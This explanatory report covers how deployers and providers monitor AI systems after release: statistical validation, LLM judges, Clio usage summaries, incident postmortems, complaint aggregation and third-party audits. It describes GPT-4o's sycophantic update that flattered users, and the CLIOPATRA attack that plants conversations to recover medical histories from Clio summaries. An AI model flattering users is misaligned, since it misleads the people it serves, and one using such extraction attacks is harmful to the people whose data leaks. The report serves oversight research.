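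Suppose the employer runs 1,000 recent applications through both versions, and the versions make different shortlisting decisions on 50 of them. A recruiter labels those 50 and finds that the old version was right in 35 cases and the new one in 15. The new version has made 20 more mistakes in 1,000 cases, so its accuracy is two percentage points lower. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The employer has detected this decline with 50 labels instead of thousands. If the versions had differed on only five applications, the employer could have skipped the labelling, because accuracy on those 1,000 cases couldn't have changed by more than half a percentage point.

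Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. When it did need labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random. The experiments used classification tasks and language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The theory assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, but a hosted language model may change a few borderline decisions between runs, so the employer should run the old version twice to see how often its decisions differ. The method's guarantees also exclude open-ended text that somebody has to judge. The method can't detect drift in the applications, since both versions process the same ones.

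If the old version is no longer available, the employer can use saved decisions, but only if it kept the applications and the software firm lets it resubmit them.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A fixed plan to check 430 cases wastes time if the tool fails badly at the start. The e-values described earlier for monitoring endpoints also work for labelled cases, and a small employer can calculate them in a spreadsheet. Suppose the employer will accept an error rate of up to 5% and mainly wants to notice if the rate reaches 10%. The e-value starts at 1. The employer multiplies it by $0.10/0.05=2$ each time the tool makes a mistake and by $0.90/0.95\approx 0.947$ each time the tool is right, and raises an alarm if the e-value reaches 20.

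If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}=1$$

so the total has no tendency to grow, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If the error rate is 10%, the alarm comes after roughly 160 cases on average, though an unlucky run could take more than 300. At an error rate of 20% it takes about 35, and five mistakes in a row at the start would be enough.

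This method needs less data than the two-period comparison, partly because it compares the tool with a fixed standard, so the employer doesn't need a second sample to measure last year's accuracy. But it would probably never detect an error rate of 6%, which is above the employer's limit but too close to it to make the total grow.

### Correcting an automatic judge

If the tool also summarises each CV, checking a summary takes longer than checking a yes-or-no decision. Many companies give this work to a "judge", a second language model that marks each output as acceptable or not. A judge can mark thousands of summaries cheaply, but it also makes mistakes.

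*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of bad outputs it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the share of outputs that the judge accepts is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

A lenient judge might accept 98% of good summaries but reject only 60% of bad ones. If the true accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, the accuracy measured with this judge would fall from 92.2% to 86.4%. The employer would see a decline of about six points instead of ten.

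Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct this error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate accuracy as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict on $N$ outputs that nobody else has checked, with 1 for acceptable and 0 for not. The second is the judge's average error on $n$ outputs for which a person has also recorded the right verdict, $Y_i$. The variance of the estimate is

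$$\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ the variance of its verdicts. With human labels alone, the variance would be $\sigma^2_Y/n$.

Suppose the judge accepts 93% of 5,000 summaries. A recruiter checks another 200, chosen at random. The judge accepts 186 of these and the recruiter 180, because the judge wrongly accepted seven and wrongly rejected one. The judge's acceptance rate is three points too high, so the corrected estimate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points. The recruiter's 200 labels alone would also give 90%, but with a margin of 4.2 points.

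The number of human labels a judge saves depends on how often it disagrees with people. If the judge is unbiased, meaning its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections balance out, the variance of its error $f-Y$ equals its disagreement rate, because the error is +1 or −1 when the judge and people disagree and 0 when they agree. When the model being tested is 90% accurate, the variance of the human labels is $0.9\times 0.1=0.09$. If the judge disagrees with people in 9% of cases, the two variances are equal and the judge saves no labels, however many outputs it marks. If it disagrees in 4% of cases, the variance falls from 0.09 to 0.04, and the employer needs 56% fewer labels for the same precision.

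A biased LLM judge can be slightly easier to correct than an unbiased one that makes as many mistakes. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) amounts to the disagreement rate minus the square of the bias, so at a given disagreement rate, the variance is lower when the mistakes mostly go in one direction.

The plain method relies fully on the judge even when the judge is poor. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) improves it by giving the judge a weight, $\lambda$:

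$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(X_i)\right)$$

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. When $N$ is very large, the best weight reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2_Y/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. The table shows how many human labels the employer would still need, with an unbiased judge, to measure an accuracy of 90% to within three points.

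| Judge | $\rho^2$ | Labels needed, plain method | Labels needed, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 384 | 384 |
| Disagrees in 15% of cases | 0.03 | 640 | 373 |
| Disagrees in 9% of cases | 0.25 | 384 | 288 |
| Disagrees in 4% of cases | 0.60 | 171 | 152 |

With the best weight, the judge that disagreed in 9% of cases reduces the number of human labels needed by about a quarter. But the employer has to estimate the weight from its few labels, and that estimate can be poor. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, makes the correction automatically, but requires at least 15 human labels and 50 outputs marked by the judge.

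Many researchers instead check that a judge mostly agrees with people and then treat its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe. With ratings from 1 to 5, several common measures of agreement were most misleading between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". For example, a judge that scores long answers higher may agree with people on most summaries and still favor a new version of the tool just because its summaries are longer. The correction also depends on which outputs people check. If a recruiter labels only the summaries that look suspicious, the error measured on those will not represent the error on the rest.

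### A routine for a small employer

One or two recruiters could run these methods together as a routine. The estimates below assume that a recruiter takes four minutes to label an application and costs $40 an hour. Actual figures will vary a lot between jobs.

| When | Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the tool | Write the labelling rules, label 300 past applications, have a second recruiter repeat 60 | 30 | $1,200 |
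| Each month | Label 40 new applications, update the e-value, look for drift | 3.5 | $140 |
| After a change to the tool | Rerun 1,000 recent applications and label about 50 changed decisions | 5 | $200 |

With one change a year, the first year takes 77 hours and costs about $3,100. Model fees add little. At $2 per million input tokens, the input for 1,000 applications of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $4.

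The labelling rules need the most thought. Recruiters can't know whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so they should label something they can check, such as whether the applicant meets the listed requirements. The 300 cases have to include both rejected and hired applicants. Recruiters should also label them without seeing the tool's score, which might sway them to agree with it. Wong, Currey and colleagues raise a similar concern about their sepsis study, in which alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that then counted as evidence of sepsis.

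The 60 repeated cases show how often two recruiters disagree. If they disagree on 10% of applications, a measured accuracy of 95% means little, and the employer should rewrite its rules before blaming the tool. If the labels are sound and the tool makes 15 mistakes in 300, its accuracy is 95%, with an interval of about 92% to 97%. The employer might also test for bias by resubmitting some CVs with only the name changed. This test needs no labels, because it only checks that the scores stay the same apart from ordinary noise.

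The recruiter can check for drift by comparing each month's applications with the original 300 on length, language, missing fields and the share the tool shortlists. A large shift is a reason to label extra cases that month.

At 40 labels a month, this routine would usually catch an error rate of 20% within about a month, but would take about four months to catch one of 10%. An employer that makes many irreversible decisions in that time should label more. One that receives only ten applications a month would learn little from the monthly check, and would depend on the software firm to combine results from several customers.

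### How many deployers test or monitor

The available surveys suggest that many organisations do less than this. Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) collected 351 responses between February and May 2025 and based most of its analysis on the 316 from organisations with an active interest in generative AI. Of these, 48% said they monitored AI systems in production, compared with 55% among technical leaders.

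The survey recruited respondents through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, so they probably paid more attention to AI governance than the average business. But only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into production, so some of those that did not monitor may have had nothing to monitor yet.

Its figure for the share of small companies that monitor is unreliable, because the list of key findings gives 9% and the conclusion gives 29%. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the 9% figure without mentioning the other.

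TechTarget's *AI governance gaps slow deployment despite rising investments* (2025) summarises a survey of more than 300 AI practitioners, of whom 30% had no formal monitoring for drift. That is a better result than Gradient Flow's, but AI practitioners are not very typical of deployers.

Neither survey's published figures show how many organisations tested a system on their own labelled cases before relying on it. A company that only tracks response times could truthfully report that it monitors its AI. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, yet Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally.

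## Finding failures through usage records and user reports

An employer that labels 40 applications a month checks a small part of its tool's work, and only for the mistakes its labelling rules cover. The host handles every request, and recruiters and applicants sometimes notice problems that nobody thought to test for.

### What a host can record

To bill its customers, a host has to record which account sent each request, which model the account asked for, and how many tokens went in and out. Most hosts also track how long each reply took and whether the request failed. Engineers call these records telemetry. Depending on the customer's contract and settings, a host such as Amazon Bedrock may also keep the prompts and replies. Consumer products such as ChatGPT also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

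Telemetry that excludes message text can reveal some faults, such as a jump in failed requests. But if a hiring tool starts scoring nurses too low, its replies will be as long, fast and expensive as before, so finding that failure requires examining the requests and replies. Providers receive millions of messages a day, too many for people to read, and the messages contain medical details, legal problems and business secrets.

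### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude without having staff read them. It works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. A standard method called k-means then sorts the answers into clusters.
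3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad topics down to narrow ones.

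Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are probably messier.

Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke its rules. Anthropic also found accounts reselling access to Claude. For this kind of enforcement work, it turns off two privacy protections that it applies in research on usage, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can also trace results back to individual accounts.

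Anthropic has also used Clio to check its misuse filters. The filters had wrongly flagged many requests for help with CVs and job applications, possibly because these contain so much personal information.

Clio has large blind spots. It analyses conversations, not their consequences, so if a user thanks Claude for bad legal advice and then acts on it, Clio has no record of the damage. The minimum cluster size also hides rare failures, however serious. The published results leave out business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. If the hiring tool ran on Claude, its CVs would not appear in these results.

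### Outside researchers and the privacy of the summaries

Anthropic chooses which questions to ask about its own data, but in a 2026 pilot it let three outside groups ask their own questions (Anthropic, 2026). The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

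The researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic chose the partners, paid for the runs and could review the results for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could aid misuse. It altered or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study.

More seriously, the researchers could not read any of the conversations, so they could not directly check whether Claude had sorted them correctly. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data because people use Claude for different things. Anthropic staff also reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it, which helps explain why the company found the pilot slow and expensive.

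Summaries can still leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations as targets. They assumed the attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. Clio's automatic privacy check missed major leaks.

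The success rate fell as the number of conversations grew. Because Anthropic samples from a very large pool, an attacker would have to plant a huge number of conversations to be confident that enough were analyzed. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that publishing the summaries gives such people a reason to try.

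The attack looks impractical against the real system for now only because it would take so much effort. Differential privacy would provide a firmer guarantee because it sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what a company publishes. Tamkin and colleagues say it is difficult to apply to written summaries, although Annamalai and colleagues cite a newer system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees.

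Logs can expose private data, which is a good reason to limit what hosts keep and who can see it. The case for collecting nothing is weaker, because telemetry and broad summaries can reveal many failures without anybody reading a conversation. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology.

### What providers publish

Most providers publish little about how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Usage and its effects on the economy were among the topics they disclosed least about, along with training data and computing power. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

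Part of the fall comes from changes to the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, made several existing ones harder, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which also covers 13 organisations, is more positive about usage data. It finds that the public has more information on AI use than ever before but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya) finds that providers have forms and email addresses for feedback but rarely publish summaries of what they receive.

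Pratt and Tanjaya attribute part of the problem to the division of work. Privacy rules and competition can stop application developers from sharing usage data with model providers, which could otherwise combine data from many applications. Pratt and Tanjaya write that the result is often "finger-pointing" when the parties haven't agreed on their responsibilities.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

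A company with full access to its own servers can still miss a failure that its users notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 start going to servers set up for very long inputs. This affects about 0.8% of requests. |
| Early August | Users complain of worse answers, but the complaints look like the usual variation in feedback. |
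| August 25–26 | Two software changes introduce two more bugs. |
| August 29 | A routine change in how Anthropic spreads traffic sends more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jump. |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers. |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the change behind the second bug. |
| September 4 | Anthropic corrects the routing and reverses the third change for one model, Haiku 3.5. |
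| September 12 | After further user reports, it reverses the third change for Opus 3. |

The second bug sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English could get an answer containing Thai characters. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which occasionally dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

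The complaints seemed to contradict each other because some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages were likely to go there too. Misrouting also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but staying below 0.0004% on Google's service. A complaint is therefore much more useful if it names the host as well as the model.

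Anthropic's benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and a task that ends correctly counts as a pass. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. User reports of bad answers therefore both alerted engineers to the problem and gave them examples to examine.

Nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change. Anthropic could later calculate how many requests were misrouted, so the routing records presumably already existed, but no automatic check tested for this fault.

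Anthropic has since written tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and it said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. The whole account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't verify the percentages.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

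User feedback can also hide a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the evidence the company had before it launched the update. The standard tests looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

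The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it judged the model by the same kind of user ratings that had helped train it. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which rewarded the model for replies that users liked. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test. An employer could make the same mistake by asking recruiters whether they like a screening tool, since they may prefer one that confirms their first impressions.

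OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Anthropic's first bug lasted for weeks but initially affected less than 1% of requests, whereas OpenAI had changed the model for everyone at once.

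OpenAI now treats behavior problems as a reason to stop a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

### Claude Code in 2026

A similar case followed at Anthropic in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding tool:

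- On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, a bug began deleting Claude's record of its own reasoning on every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on April 20.

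Anthropic had made the first change deliberately, because its own tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. It considered this worthwhile until users disagreed. The second fault was harder for staff to reproduce because of two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company. That fault probably also caused separate complaints that usage allowances were running out too quickly.

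The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. MarginLab's 50 daily programming tasks would probably have missed a drop of that size over four days. Hourly tests of Anthropic's API would have missed all three faults, because these were in the coding tool and did not affect the API.

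Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made the fixes possible. It also said it would have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### Turning complaints into evidence

A programmer whose code stops working knows something is wrong, but a rejected job applicant does not know whether the hiring tool made a mistake, let alone whether it makes that mistake more often for people like them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many problems become visible only when somebody combines reports, and that systems which handle each report separately seem to have had little wider effect.

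*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining usage records with user reports by comparing a group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone who went through the system.

Suppose 10,000 people apply through the hiring tool, and 2,000 of them have a gap in their employment. The software firm receives 100 complaints from people who think the tool wrongly marked them down, and 35 of those complaints come from applicants with gaps. These applicants are 20% of the total but file 35% of the complaints, so they complain 1.75 times as often as the average applicant.

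Some of that difference may arise because people with gaps are quicker to complain. If $\mu_G$ is the group's share of complaints and $\mu_G^0$ its share of applicants, then

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{harm}\mid G)}{\Pr(\text{harm})}\ \ge\ \frac{\mu_G/\mu_G^0}{b}$$

where $b$ is the most by which the group's number of complaints per actual harm could exceed the average. If the firm assumes that $b$ is 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

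With only 100 complaints, the 35% could be partly luck. One of Dai and colleagues' tests therefore uses e-values, the betting method described earlier for monitoring endpoints. The firm first sets the share of complaints that it could explain by readiness to complain alone, here $1.25\times 20\%=25\%$. It starts with a total of 1 and updates the total after each complaint:

$$\text{new total}=\text{old total}\times\bigl(1+\lambda(x-0.25)\bigr)$$

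Here $x$ is 1 if the complaint comes from someone with a gap and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda=0.5$, a complaint from the group multiplies the total by 1.375, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.875. If the group's true share of complaints were 25%, these multipliers would average exactly 1.

After the 100 complaints, the total is about 12, short of the 20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. If complaints kept arriving in the same proportions, the total would reach 20 after about 120 complaints. A firm that watched ten groups at once would need a total of 200 to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm. At the same proportions, the total would reach 200 after about 215 complaints. Dai and colleagues also adjust $\lambda$ as complaints arrive, because nobody knows the best value in advance.

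The researchers ran the method on past reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. One version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, by March 23, 2021. They already knew which side effect to look for, which made the task easier than it would have been at the time.

A small employer might wait years for 120 complaints, but a software firm could combine complaints from all its customers. The calculation depends on the group's share of all applicants, including those who never complain. The people who complain don't know that share, so the firm would need each employer to report how many applicants belong to each group.

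### Whether complaints are too biased to use

A firm can't tell from complaints how often a tool fails, because satisfied people rarely write in, but it can tell which groups the tool fails more often. If applicants in every group exaggerate equally, the exaggeration cancels out when the firm compares shares. Bias distorts the comparison only when it differs between groups, and $b$ allows for that difference.

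Dai and colleagues tested how much such bias matters using 2019 mortgage data from three large US lenders. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The data contained no complaints, so they simulated complaints in three ways and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table shows average results for the betting test, which was set to flag any group with more than 1.2 times its expected share of complaints.

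| Who complains | Complaints before the first alarm | True risk of the flagged group, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 |
| Everyone whom a lender refused | 519 | 1.65 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 |

In the last row, the people with the weakest cases complained most, but the test still flagged groups that lenders had refused unusually often despite healthy finances. Stricter settings needed far more data. To flag a group with 1.8 times its expected share, the test needed between about 4,600 and 16,400 complaints. A faster, less rigorous test was less reliable. At one setting, when people with poor finances complained most, the groups it flagged had only 1.05 times the average risk.

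These results suggest that moderately biased complaints are usable, although a real lender would probably receive far fewer complaints than the simulations assumed. Lenders also consider more than a debt ratio, so a flagged group would be a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. A campaign that encouraged one group to complain could make $b$ much larger than the firm had assumed and set off a false alarm.

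A low rate of complaints is harder to interpret than a high one. If applicants with employment gaps are used to rejection and seldom complain, their share of complaints may stay below their share of applicants even if the tool treats them badly. The firm can reduce the risk of missing this problem by telling applicants that it uses an automated tool and making it easy to complain, or by testing the tool directly on labelled cases from that group.

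### Flaw reports and protection for testers

Some people look for failures on purpose. A good flaw report gives the exact input, the model version and the steps to reproduce the problem, so the company can start working on it without waiting for many similar complaints.

Researchers often have to break a provider's rules to find a flaw, for example by trying to make a model produce something forbidden. This looks much like misuse to the provider, so the researchers may lose their accounts or face legal action. A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith.

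In 2025, Wan and colleagues added flaw reporting to their Index, asking whether companies pay for reports of flaws, explain how to submit them and publish a policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. A point on the last question shows only that a policy exists, so testers still have to read it to see how well it protects them. OpenAI disclosed enough to earn the point on paying for reports and Anthropic did not, although Anthropic scored higher on the Index as a whole.

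Reward programs mostly cover security. Partnership on AI finds that providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on wider safety problems. A researcher who finds that a model gives older applicants lower scores might therefore have nowhere obvious to report it and no promise of protection.

Annamalai and colleagues avoided this risk by attacking a copy of Clio on their own machines and reporting the results to Anthropic. They could do so because Anthropic had published Clio's design and instructions. Other companies have similar systems but had not documented them well enough to test. The company that disclosed the most therefore received the most criticism, which gives its competitors a reason to disclose less.

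### What incident databases miss

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of harm from many companies' systems, which makes them useful for learning what kinds of failure happen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the number of documented incidents is increasing, but this doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous per use, because more people use AI each year and journalists pay more attention to it. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many times people had used each system, and providers seldom publish that.

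Dai and colleagues exclude databases of this kind from their method because the entries tend to be large, one-off events. Their test needs many reports about the same system and information about who was affected. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents may add cases the press never hears about, but a slightly low score on a CV is very unlikely to count as one. Applicants usually receive only a rejection, without the score or the name of the tool, so they have nothing to put in a report.

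## Outside auditors and continuing access

An outside auditor can ask for the hiring tool's scores and instructions, which a rejected applicant never sees. How useful the audit is depends on what the companies hand over, how soon the system changes afterwards and who pays the auditor.

### Audits and monitoring

An audit ends in a judgement, unlike monitoring, which produces measurements for as long as a system is in use. The auditor examines a company's systems, records and claims, and reports whether the claims are true or whether the company meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), with co-authors from more than 20 other organisations.

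A one-off audit goes out of date quickly. If an auditor approves the hiring tool in January and the host compresses the model in February, the audit report describes a system no longer in use. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues detected nearly one suspected change per endpoint per year, so a yearly audit could easily be obsolete before the next one. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessments of AI are still mostly snapshots, and that companies often update their systems without letting the assessors test the new version.

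Under a standing arrangement, the auditor keeps access and revises the conclusion when something changes. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. An auditor would review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor endpoint behavior with automatic tests. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if any of them stopped holding. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review. Reopening the audit whenever a host replaced a failed machine, for example, would waste a lot of money.

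### What an auditor can see

The table shows what four kinds of access would add to an audit of the hiring tool.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit test CVs and compare the scores | How the tool treats those CVs today | Whether real applicants get the same version |
| Logs | Compare scores and shortlists for real applicants | How the tool treated past applicants | Anything the company did not record |
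| Model internals | Examine the weights, retrain the model, switch off its safeguards | What the model can do if the safeguards fail | How employers use the scores |
| Staff and documents | Interview engineers, read records of decisions | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whatever staff conceal |

Most outside evaluators of the leading models had only the first kind of access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. Companies have reason to refuse more access because an auditor could leak model weights or trade secrets. To reduce this risk, they could lend auditors monitored computers or have them work on site, as companies do when a possible buyer inspects confidential files. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, since a company that sees them can train its model to pass.

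An auditor with deep access to one system can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company, which may run its best-known product carefully while giving a particular customer a version with weaker safeguards. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and they define four levels of assurance according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical access and length | What the auditor could report | What the auditor could miss | Estimated cost |
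|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Outputs and a few internal documents, for weeks | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some internals, log samples and staff interviews, for months | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
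| 3, high | All models and records, for years | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous access, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 2, the auditor would also use statistical fingerprints, like those described earlier for endpoints, to confirm that the company had deployed the audited model. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier models, meaning those no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They call level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. They stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and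 Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the demand for audits.

The proposal covers companies that develop frontier models, not those that only use them or build products on them. In the hiring example, the model provider would be audited, but the software firm and the employer would not. A Level 1 audit alone costs roughly 100 to 200 times the $3,100 estimated earlier for an employer's first year of local validation, though thousands of customers could rely on it.

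### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access can still write a favorable report to keep a client. Some accounting rules treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few frontier companies. AI evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the next model, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a company risks losing access if it criticizes the company.

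The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that an audit often sold for less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

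The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
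- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a 20% chance of a re-check is a strong threat to an auditor who falsifies many readings. If each reading has the same independent chance of selection, an auditor who falsifies ten will escape every re-check only about 11% of the time, because $0.8^{10}\approx 0.107$.

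Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the real figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the research. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

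Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the choice of auditors. The old system already had rules against misconduct. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation for AI auditors, with the threat of losing it, but similar measures had not been enough in Gujarat.

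Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable to auditors even with re-checks.

### How far the experiment carries over to AI

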